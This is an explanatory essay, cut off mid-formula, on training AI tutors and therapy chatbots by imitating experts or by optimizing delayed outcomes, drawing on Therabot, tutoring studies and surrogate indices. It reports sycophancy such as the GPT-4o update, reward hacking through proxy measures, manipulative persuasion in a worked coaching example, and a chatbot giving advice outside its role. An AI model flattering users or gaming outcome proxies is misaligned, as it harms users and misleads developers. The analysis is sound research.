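# Imitating Expert Practitioners or Optimizing Outcomes: Training AI for Beneficial Long-Term Influence

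## What is being compared

Beneficial long-term influence is the kind of change that a good teacher, tutor, coach, counselor or therapist brings about in a person over months. These practitioners help people know, do or cope with things they could not before. The benefits appear well after the conversation, such as in an exam the following year or an avoided relapse, and some of the acts that produce them are unwelcome at the time. People now take their studies and personal troubles to chatbots as well, so developers have to decide how to train an AI system for this work. They can train it to copy what skilled practitioners do or reward it for how people fare afterward.

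Physics teaching offers a well-measured example of help that is unwelcome. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory college courses to active instruction, where students work on problems in class, or to lectures by experienced and highly rated instructors. Both groups received the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, the lecture students agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class and that the instructor was effective, and the results were the same when the experiment was repeated the next semester.

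The gap is common but not universal. In survey data from *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classrooms with much group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classrooms with little. But medical students in a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt they had learned more from the active session, possibly because advanced students are better judges of their own learning. Higher satisfaction therefore accompanies more learning in some cases and less in others, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

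In exposure therapy, a treatment for anxiety and trauma, the therapist deliberately provokes distress so that the patient can learn that the feared outcome may not come, or is easier to tolerate than they predicted. *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* describes how a clinician who finds this distress hard to watch can make the exercise easier or abandon it. Both people may feel immediate relief, but the patient's belief that they cannot cope grows stronger. A satisfaction rating collected at that moment would reward the clinician's mistake. In *Understanding stakeholder views on dialectical behavior therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, an interview study, all the patients had a temporary worsening of symptoms such as nightmares and flashbacks when exposure began. One patient described the process as a “wound that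 opens up to heal better”.

Discomfort also doesn't prove that something is helping. *Exposure Therapy for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* cites an evaluation in which 40% of veterans had no clinically significant reduction in symptoms, along with some evidence that prolonged exposure makes a fraction of patients worse. A practitioner has to judge which unpleasant act will help which person. The two ways of training an AI differ in how the AI acquires that judgment.

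### Why rewarding satisfaction fails

Developers usually train chatbots on raters' comparisons of responses within a single session, making responses like the preferred one more likely. This training mostly uses neither practitioners' judgment nor later results. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) contrast this method with long-horizon outcomes, which are effects that appear days, weeks or longer after the conversation, such as reduced regret or sustained progress toward a goal. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Raters prefer the soothing answer each time, and it may not be wrong on any one evening. Over several weeks, though, it can put off an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single turns don't capture that delay. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls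 the narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". It adds that training is only one of several causes of the harms it lists, which include weakened skills and emotional dependence.

What users prefer can differ from what benefits them, even within one sitting. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments on chats about an interpersonal conflict. They compared a sycophantic model, which agrees with users and affirms them without good grounds, with a non-sycophantic one. Participants rated the sycophantic model's quality higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% when they read a hypothetical chat and by 10% when they chatted live. The experiments measured stated willingness, not how the conflicts ended. Still, a developer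 who trained on those quality ratings would have favored the model that left people less willing to make peace.

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and announced a plan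 to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That measure would cover a longer period but still rely on users' own reports, and satisfied users can be mistaken about how much they have gained.

### Imitation and outcome optimization

Imitation means training a model to predict and reproduce what practitioners did in recorded or written sessions. The model takes in a session up to some point, *h*, and assigns a probability to each possible next utterance. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

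L = −log p(u | h)

where *u* is what the practitioner in fact said next. The loss is close to zero when the model gave *u* a high probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Nothing in the formula refers to the client's later life. A session that changed someone for good and a session that wasted an hour count equally, unless somebody sorts the recordings beforehand.

Outcome optimization uses reinforcement learning to raise a measure of how people fare after the model's actions. The model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. What training raises, on average over many conversations, is the return

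G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, the later terms are the rewards for the steps that follow, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. For an AI tutor or coach, most of these rewards might be zero, with the last one carrying the delayed outcome: a later exam, a relapse, or an independent rating of how well the person is functioning, weeks or more after the conversation. Training then has to establish which of many remarks made the difference, a difficulty that researchers call credit assignment. Anderson and colleagues warn that feedback grows sparse and noisy as the period lengthens, and that training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. Besides, the final figure is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can go up without the result that people want.

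Commercial developers already use both methods. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI says it first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. It is still unclear whom to imitate, or what to reward, when the aim is a change that takes months.

The number *n* in the second formula is the optimization horizon, or how many steps ahead an action's consequences count toward its training reward. Much influence takes time, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a system cannot carry out a form of influence during training if it needs more steps than the horizon includes. This limit applies both to teaching a user a complex concept and to manipulating the user's preferences.

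At *n* = 1, training is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward for an action counts and the system gains nothing by setting up later rewards. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that this removes the incentive to take actions that are bad in the short term for the sake of a long-term benefit. The exposure therapist takes exactly such actions. A myopic system rewarded only for the client's satisfaction would have no incentive to bring up anything hard.

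The immediate reward can, however, be expert approval, which an expert gives to an action because they predict that it will help, before anyone has seen a result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines expert approval with myopic training. Giving approval requires a different skill from providing behavior to imitate. Leike and colleagues note that, in myopic methods generally, the person who gives the reward need not be able to produce the desired behavior, only to reward the individual actions that lead to it.

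### Manipulation

A system that can change people over months can also change them in ways they would object to. Manipulation is influence that works by covert, deceptive or exploitative means and that the person would reject if they understood it. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four axes along which definitions vary but does not settle on a single definition.

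The axes are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This definition distinguishes systematic patterns from random slips without claiming that the system has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. Under one account of harm that the paper reviews, an action harms someone if, on balance, they would have been better off without it. Applying this account requires estimating how the person would have developed without the action, since people also change a good deal on their own.

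The main difference between a therapist and a manipulator is that the manipulator's influence is covert. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if the person knows but does not assent. Exposure therapy can be frightening without being manipulative, provided that the patient knows what is coming. There is also a practical reason to tell patients. Clinicians in *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* reported that patients unprepared for the rise in discomfort may end treatment early and be less inclined to seek help again.

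An incentive to influence people does not by itself show that a system is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of math exercises so that students learn more. Training rewards such a system for changing what students believe, and without that incentive it would be useless. The same is true of every AI tutor or coach that learns from outcomes, so how a system influences people matters more than whether it does. The paper also explains how both imitation and optimization can lead a system to manipulate people without any designer intending it. The system may imitate human data that contains manipulation, or it may optimize for human feedback that manipulation can improve.

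### A coaching example

Suppose a coach has a client who avoids conflict at work. The coach can reassure the client (action A), rehearse a hard conversation that the client has been putting off (action B), or persuade the client that they have already changed (action C). For each action, the table gives invented figures for how often practitioners choose it, how clients rate the session out of 5, and how much progress clients have made after three months, scored out of 100 by the clients themselves and by an independent assessor.

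| Action | Practitioners' choice | Session rating | Self-reported progress | Independently assessed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassure | 20% | 4.6 | 50 | 50 |
| B: rehearse | 79% | 3.9 | 65 | 65 |
| C: persuade | 1% | 4.3 | 80 | 40 |

A model that optimizes session ratings picks A, and its clients make 50 points of real progress. A model that optimizes self-report picks C, which appears best at 80 but produces only 40 points of real progress, less than plain reassurance. A model that optimizes the independent assessment picks B, which produces 65. Imitation spreads probability across all three actions, because its average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the practitioners' frequencies. If the model samples its actions from those probabilities, its clients make 0.20 × 50 + 0.79 × 65 + 0.01 × 40 = 61.75 points of progress on average.

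The numbers only illustrate the choice, and small changes to them can alter how the methods rank. If the practitioners reassured in 79% of sessions and rehearsed in 20%, imitation would average 52.9. If action C raised self-reported progress only to 60, a model that optimizes self-report would choose B and do as well as one that optimizes the independent assessment.

Action C also differs on the four axes depending on how the model came to it. For the model that optimizes self-report, training rewarded C because it raises the client's answer to a question three months later. The incentive is clear, the client does not know that their answer was the target, and they end up 10 points lower than if the coach had reassured them. Intent is harder to establish, since the model may plan for that answer or may have learned whatever behavior earned the most reward. The imitating model produces the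 same words in one session out of a hundred, and the client cannot tell from the words which model they are talking to. This model was not rewarded for the client's answer. It reproduces what a practitioner said, and that practitioner may have sincerely believed that the client had changed.

The result of 65 depends on an assessor who examines clients after three months. Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation later changed the user's behavior, so developers seldom have the figures in the last column.

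## The case for imitating skilled practitioners

Developers who lack figures on later progress can still copy people who have watched clients for months at a time. A therapist sees the same patient week after week, and a teacher meets the class again after the exam. The case for imitation starts from this experience and has four steps:

1. Practitioners' habits already contain much of what they, their teachers and their profession have learned about delayed effects.
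2. A model that accurately predicts a practitioner's next move inherits the foresight behind that move.
3. The model's training loss has no term for how the client responds later, so changing the client cannot improve the model's score.
4. Practitioners already make tolerable choices when a person's preferences shift and nobody agrees on the objective. A model that copies them makes similar choices.

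A practitioner's habits can reflect knowledge of long-term effects. In exposure therapy, for example, a new therapist learns from a manual or supervisor to continue when the patient is distressed, and doesn't have to rediscover what happens to patients whose therapists stop too soon. Habits also preserve mistakes, so the case for imitation depends on how reliable practitioners are.

Suppose a therapist presses on with one patient and slows down with another. To give the therapist's move a high probability in both cases, a model has to learn what in the conversation distinguishes the two patients. It doesn't need a record of how either patient fared, but it can't learn a difference that the therapist saw in the patient's face and the transcript leaves out.

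The coaching example illustrates the claim about the training loss. A model that matches the practitioners' frequencies (20% reassure, 79% rehearse, 1% persuade) has an average loss of about 0.55, using natural logarithms. If the model shifted to reassuring in 10% of sessions, rehearsing in 40% and persuading in 50%, clients' self-reported progress would rise from about 62 points to 71. The loss would also rise, to about 1.19, and training would push the model back toward what practitioners do. A model that optimizes self-report would earn more reward for the same shift. Imitation protects against this shift only while clients' reactions stay out of the training data, and a developer who trains on the sessions that clients liked best lets those reactions back in.

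The last argument for imitation applies when it is unclear what anyone should optimize. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food anyway. They compare eight possible AI objectives for cases where preferences change and find a flaw in every one. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a unifying theory. An experienced dietitian has met many clients like Alice and responds reasonably. A model that imitated the dietitian could do the same without first settling which preferences should count.

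Parts of this argument appear in published work. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world, for example, unless its user would. But Christiano concludes that a system able to copy people only approximately offers no such guarantee. He also observes that a planning algorithm might help to predict what plan a person will follow, which fits the idea that good prediction includes some foresight. Carroll and colleagues' remark is about human helpers in general, and they draw from it only the hope that AI assistants could strike acceptable trade-offs too. The point about the loss follows from the formula for imitation. The claims about practitioners'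 habits and foresight are a reconstruction of what a defender of imitation could add to these sources.

For an AI coach, the “you” in Christiano's sentence has to mean a practitioner instead of the user, so the promise becomes that the model never does anything a good coach wouldn't do.

### Building Therabot

The best-documented attempt to train an AI therapist by imitation is Therabot, a chatbot that clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and psychiatrist Michael Heinz began developing at Dartmouth in 2019. Jacobson described its early failures in two podcast interviews, *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (What's Your Problem?, 2025) and *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health* (Depresh Mode).

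The team first trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. Research linking forums for cancer survivors to better mental health gave the team some reason to do this. When testers typed that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model replied, in Jacobson's paraphrase, that it felt depressed every day, had a hard time getting out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The model was imitating the forums quite successfully, since one message of despair can easily follow another where people describe their depression.

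The team then trained a new model on thousands of psychotherapy training videos, in which a therapist works with a consenting patient or an actor. When testers asked this model the same question, it answered "mm-hmm". Within about five turns, it often traced the user's problems to their mother or parents, whom the user had not mentioned. The Daily Beast's *Chatbots Are Taking Over the World of Therapy*, published before the clinical trial, also reports this pattern. The team found about one in ten of the model's replies acceptable, meaning personalized, clinically appropriate and responsive to the conversation.

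Jacobson blames the data for both failures. A therapist who nods and says “go on” may be responding exactly right in person, but the same words achieve little in a chat window. Christiano takes a person “in the AI's situation” to be someone operating the AI by remote control, with outputs in exactly the same format as the AI's own. The videos did not meet this condition, and a therapist who could only type would probably not have typed “mm-hmm”. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against copying speech into text than against copying therapists.

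The team then wrote its own sessions. Researchers who test a therapy describe each session in a manual so that different therapists can deliver it the same way. Team members read the manuals for treatments supported by randomized trials and chose techniques that would work in a chat. These included most of the techniques in cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps patients change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The writers invented patients with particular problems and personalities, then wrote both sides of the conversation, including the exact reply they wanted from the model. A second person reviewed every dialogue before it entered the training data. About 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours on the project. Jacobson said on *Depresh Mode* that experts wrote and reviewed the dialogues, but on *What's Your Problem?* he said that the writers included graduate students and undergraduates.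 Some of the expertise must therefore have come from the manuals.

About six months before ChatGPT launched, the team judged that nine in ten replies were what it wanted, up from one in ten. The rise is large, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Language models were improving during those years, and the judges worked on the project.

The written sessions support the first step of the argument, because delayed outcomes shaped Therabot even though its training did not reward them. Trials had measured how patients fared after treatment, manuals recorded the treatments that did well, and writers turned the manuals into dialogues. The model learned from ideal sessions written for the purpose. Neither interview describes a model trained on recordings of ordinary practice, and even the videos were teaching material, so a developer with an archive of everyday therapy sessions can't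 assume that copying them would work as well.

The writers also left out some of what therapists do. A psychologist may interview a new patient for three or even six hours before offering any treatment. App users wouldn't accept that, so Therabot starts on the problem they bring. The writers kept other practices, such as Socratic questioning, in which the therapist asks questions that lead patients to test a distorted belief for themselves. Jacobson contrasts this with many general chatbots, which mostly validate what the user says.

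For two more years, testers tried to get the model to endorse things that would make a user's mental health worse. Earlier versions would help with weight loss without any context about the user, which is dangerous if the user has an eating disorder. Whenever the testers found a weakness, the team wrote new dialogues to cover it. The model was still learning by imitation, but the testers had to find what was missing from the examples.

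In August 2026 Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team never optimizes for engagement for its own sake and that Therabot “really is optimized toward measures of human wellbeing”. The training he and Jacobson describe uses written dialogues, so “optimized” probably refers to the design's purpose, not to a training reward. Heinz also said the team had never trained the model on participants' conversations. If so, Therabot could not have learned from one user's reactions how to get better reactions from the next.

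### The 2025 trial

The team's ratings of single replies can't show whether patients get better. Heinz and colleagues tested that in a randomized trial published in NEJM AI in 2025. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth center behind Therabot, describes the design. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks to start a conversation, and they could continue without prompts for four more. Participants reported their own symptoms at the start, after four weeks and after eight.

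*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's independent review of the trial, reports results on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, Therabot users had improved by an average of 6.13 points, compared with 2.63 points for people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the improvements were 7.93 and 4.22 points. A drop of 5 points or more is clinically meaningful, and the Therabot group's average improvement exceeded that threshold. But by eight weeks people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much without Therabot, so its advantage was 3.71 points.

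For the other conditions, the review gives Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect. For anxiety, d was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For weight concerns, it was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.63 estimate runs from 0.07, which is almost no effect, to 1.18.

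Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives more striking figures, with average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These are the changes among Therabot users, without subtracting the improvement among people on the waiting list.

A comparison with a waiting list shows how people fare with the treatment and without it. Many patients realistically face that choice. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Jacobson says he wanted to compare Therabot with no treatment before trying harder comparisons. But a waiting list can't separate the effect of Therabot's training from the effects of daily prompts, having something to talk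 to at any hour and expecting to get better. The trial was also not blinded, so participants knew which group they were in when they rated their own symptoms.

Waiting lists also tend to make treatments look better than they are. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 333 randomized trials with 41,480 participants. The average effect of therapy was 0.95 standard deviations compared with a waiting list and 0.63 compared with usual care. Patients in therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial. The difference arose mainly because people on waiting lists improved less than people in usual care. They may have put off changing until their treatment began. The analysis excluded treatments without human support, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the Therabot figures might shrink.

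About 27% of participants were already receiving treatment, and Jacobson said in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that people on the waiting list were free to seek other therapy. In the same interview, he compared Therabot's effects to those of about 16 weeks of the best in-person therapy, but he was comparing results from separate trials with different patients. His team wants to test Therabot directly against human therapists in a trial, which would provide much better evidence.

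The trial is evidence that a model trained largely on expert-designed dialogues can help people over eight weeks. Its main limitation for comparing training methods is that it tested only one chatbot, with no version trained on ordinary sessions or rewarded for outcomes. The trial therefore doesn't show whether imitation is why the chatbot helped.

Staff also read every message, although only after it had reached the user. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson usually read each one within about an hour. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

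The team was surprised when several users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease and Therabot told them how to treat it instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice fairly reasonable but did not want a therapy chatbot to give it, and staff told the users to contact a physician. This is a small counterexample to the claim that a model trained to imitate experts will act as they would, because the model did something that the writers of its training dialogues would not have had a therapist do. The National Elf Service review quotes the trial paper as describing a language model “fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues”. If the model had already learned from other text, the medical advice may have come from there. However, Valley News reports that Heinz said the team trained its own model from scratch.

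Dominic Candido, a psychologist who has practiced for 35 years and has no part in the project, told Valley News about a different problem. He praised Therabot's grounding in clinical data and cognitive behavioral therapy, but worried about its 24-hour access. His own patients can reach him in an emergency but not to ask a question, because he thinks constant availability can make people dependent. This habit gives up something now for a later benefit, but a model that copies only what therapists say can't learn it, because it concerns when they talk. Therabot's users could write at any time, and some wrote when they couldn't sleep. Heinz said that some had formed a bond with the bot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended. His team now plans a formal hand-off at the end of each study.

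### Evidence since the trial

In July 2026 Dartmouth reported that several further trials of Therabot were finishing or about to start, and that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to eventually bring it into use. A month later it was still available only in research studies. Most of the evidence therefore still comes from the first trial. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, calls for larger trials that ideally compare chatbots with other active treatments. It also notes that the eating-disorder group in the Therabot trial was at risk of a disorder but had no established one, so the result is more relevant to prevention than to treatment.

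Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made one of the missing comparisons in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which assigned 147 adults to another therapy app, ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no intervention. ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on small practical steps, and its developers adapted a general model through prompts and a specialized architecture. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had improved more on the PHQ-9 depression scale than the group without a chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

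This pilot study enrolled people who were not in psychiatric treatment, 44 in the ChatMind group and 60 in the ChatGPT group, and it could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The study also did not test Therabot's kind of training, because ChatMind was a general model given instructions. Still, if people can feel less depressed after three weeks with a general chatbot, some of Therabot's benefit may come from having any capable chatbot to talk to.

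Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 adults who used a model built for mental health, with measurements every two weeks and a final one at ten weeks. The study ran slightly longer than the Therabot trial but had no control group. People on Therabot's waiting list improved by more than 4 points in eight weeks, so improvement among users alone would be weak evidence of the chatbot's effect.

### Copying teachers' decisions

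While Therabot's writers gave their model finished replies, Wang and colleagues, working in education, tried to capture the decisions that come before a reply. Their method, Bridge, focuses on how a math tutor responds to a student's mistake. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023) explains how they worked with four experienced math teachers, using observations and interviews to catalog patterns in the teachers' decisions. The teachers also rewrote tutors' responses to student mistakes to be more useful and caring.

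The researchers used this work to build a sequence of decisions, each with its own set of options. One step is to identify the intention behind the chosen strategy. Two of the teachers helped develop the process, and the other two helped validate it. The researchers checked that it matched the teachers' thinking by having them apply it to new conversations.

Recording teachers' intentions could strengthen the claim that a model learns foresight from the practitioners it imitates. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" may want to find the student's misunderstanding, or may already know what it is and want the student to notice it. The teacher's next step should depend on which purpose the question serves. A model that learns from transcripts has to infer that purpose, whereas Bridge records it. However, the method relies on teachers being able to explain decisions they usually make quickly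 and without comment.

Wang and colleagues later tested Tutor CoPilot, which uses a language model and teaching expertise to guide human tutors during their sessions. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic if their tutor had access to it. The system cost about $20 per tutor a year. Tutors found it helpful but said that some suggestions used language unsuited to the student's grade. They could reword a bad suggestion before it reached the student, whereas Therabot's users saw each reply before the staff did.

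Mastery of a lesson topic is an early result, and there is much less evidence about later learning. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that a full year of tutoring with Tutor CoPilot may raise scores on an end-of-year test by 0.024 standard deviations, but the researchers had not designed the trial to measure that effect. The trial also compared tutors with the system to tutors without it, so it can't separate the effect of the teaching expertise from that of having a language model at hand.

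## The case for optimizing delayed outcomes

People who want to train AI on delayed outcomes care most about results like the end-of-year test, which Tutor CoPilot's researchers could only estimate roughly. A tutor or therapist is supposed to leave someone better off, and closely imitating good practice doesn't show that this happened. If a respected practice fails, a model that copies it will fail in the same way, and its training loss will not show the problem. A model could have learned to reproduce the popular physics lectures in the Deslauriers experiment almost perfectly without anyone finding out that students learned more in active classes.

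In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) make this argument for tutoring. Other researchers had taught language models to emulate effective human tutors, but it was still unclear whether this maximizes what students learn. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that a reward based on student outcomes could bring AI tutors closer to the goals of education.

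Defenders of outcome training can also claim part of Therabot's success, since clinical trials had shaped the manuals behind its dialogues. But trial results take years to reach manuals and then scripts, and a trial usually tests a whole treatment at once. Training on outcomes would test individual remarks in the same way, and could continue after release.

Outcomes are useful for training only if there is something to compare them with. People on Therabot's waiting list improved too, so training on improvement alone would reward whatever a chatbot happened to say to people who were recovering anyway. Developers have to identify which conversations left people better off than other conversations would have.

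### How the training works

The developer first decides which outcome to measure, when, and who will measure it. In the coaching example, this decision alone determined whether the model rehearsed hard conversations with clients or persuaded them that they had already changed.

Old records of sessions and their later results are an easy source of training data, but they can mislead. Suppose therapists give the hardest exercises to patients who are already coping well. Those patients will do better later, and a model trained on the records may wrongly predict that hard exercises help everyone. A developer can avoid this by randomly varying the model's replies among similar clients, so that the replies don't depend on how well each client is already coping. Another option is to collect data from simulated clients, which are models that play the student or patient.

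Training then has to assign credit. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, show one way to do it with a mathematics tutor. For each problem, the tutor holds eight complete conversations with a simulated client, and each conversation receives a single reward at the end. The method compares the conversations with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

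Here rᵢ is the reward for conversation *i*, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which is positive if the conversation earned more than the average for conversations on the same problem. For example, if four conversations earned 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, their advantages would be about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

The last step is to train the tutor so that its words in the best conversation become more likely and its words in the worst one become less likely. The updated tutor then holds new conversations, and the process repeats.

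Every word the tutor produced in a conversation gets the same credit, so a pointless remark in a successful conversation becomes more likely along with the hint that made it succeed. Over many conversations these errors average out, because the hint appears more often in successful conversations than in unsuccessful ones, while the pointless remark appears equally often in both.

Detecting the delayed effect of a single remark can require a very large number of real people. Suppose that one of the dozens of remarks a model makes in a session raises clients' scores after three months by 2 points, while the scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 1,600 clients who heard the remark and as many who didn't.

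Researchers have tried to make the problem smaller. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, the tutor condenses the conversation so far into a simple description of the student's state, then chooses a high-level action. The same state and action recur far more often than the same sentence, so there is more evidence about each choice.

Another option is to reward each reply separately, for instance with a score for good teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutors built on large language models, describes the trade-off between such frequent rewards and delayed outcomes. Frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to game. Delayed outcomes are closer to actual learning, but they are noisy and often depend on a simulated client.

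### Waiting for results

If the outcome is measured after twelve months, a developer can complete about one full learning cycle a year. Enrolling new clients every month would produce monthly results, but each set would describe a model that was already a year old. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues always train their tutor on conversations with its current version. One pass through their 10,000 training problems, at eight conversations each, requires 80,000 conversations. A language model can play the student in all of them during one training run, but real students' results on next year's exam wouldn't be available in that time.

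Testing a system against delayed outcomes is slow even when the course lasts only five months. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data from a summer 2024 pilot to calibrate a system that chooses practice problems. Students used the calibrated version from January 2025 and took the final exam in June.

The usual remedy is to predict the late outcome from early measures. Cancer researchers already use tumor size in this way as a stand-in for mortality. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction:

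index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The right-hand side is the average late outcome *Y* among people with early measures *s* and background characteristics *x*. Researchers estimate it from older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. They then run a new experiment, collect only the early measures, and calculate the index for each participant. They estimate the long-term effect as the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

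Athey and colleagues tried this on a job training experiment in California, which a World Bank blog post describes as a program to help welfare recipients find work. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller than with the nine-year results. The estimate can be more precise because many things besides the program affect whether someone has a job nine years later, and the index leaves out much of that variation.

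The index can also guide decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a commercial study of customer revenue, found that estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Policies optimized directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the status quo. These results are encouraging for the general method, but revenue is much easier to measure than a client's functioning.

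Companies often use cruder versions of the surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners in industry used the term for any function of early effects that they interpreted as an estimate of the late effect. The simplest was one early effect, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, an AI tutor's developer might estimate the gain on the final exam as half the gain on this week's quiz.

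The index is valid only if the early measures capture everything about the treatment that matters for the late outcome. Athey and colleagues express this as a requirement that, among people with the same early measures, the late outcome be independent of whether they received the treatment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two other assumptions. Within the experiment, nothing unmeasured may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare. The early measures must also predict the late outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

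A new tactic can violate these conditions. Suppose the coach's developer has records showing that clients who have difficult conversations more often in the first month function better after a year. The index predicts a client's score after a year as 50 points plus 5 for each conversation. Clients without a coach have one conversation and score 55. Rehearsing with the coach raises the number to three, so the index predicts 65, which is what these clients score.

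Now suppose the model learns to write the client's side of each conversation for the client to read aloud. Clients hold five conversations in the first month, and the index predicts a score of 75. But they haven't learned to handle conflict, and after a year they score 55, the same as people without a coach. The prediction is too high because holding five conversations was a sign of growing confidence in the old records, but clients can now do it by reading a script.

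This danger is greater in reinforcement learning than in an ordinary experiment, where the treatment is chosen in advance. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the index, including tactics that never appear in the old records. The index can also be too low for a therapy that is working. For example, patients who begin exposure therapy may get temporarily worse, which could lower their scores on an index based mainly on patients in gentler treatments.

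A developer can limit the damage by continuing to follow clients for the full year and checking the index against their actual results. Athey and colleagues provide methods for testing their assumptions with additional outcomes as they become available. The model can then learn quickly from the index while the developer corrects the index about once a year. Between corrections, though, many users may talk to a model that has learned the wrong tactic.

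### Tutors trained on predicted learning

Scarlatos and colleagues used a prediction with a much shorter reach, namely whether the student's next answer would be correct. They collected possible replies at each point in a set of math dialogues, some from human tutors and others from language models. A student model then estimated the probability that each reply would lead to a correct answer. GPT-4o rated the same replies for teaching quality, including whether they identified the student's error, offered a useful hint and avoided giving away the answer. The combined score was

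s = λy + (1 − λ)r

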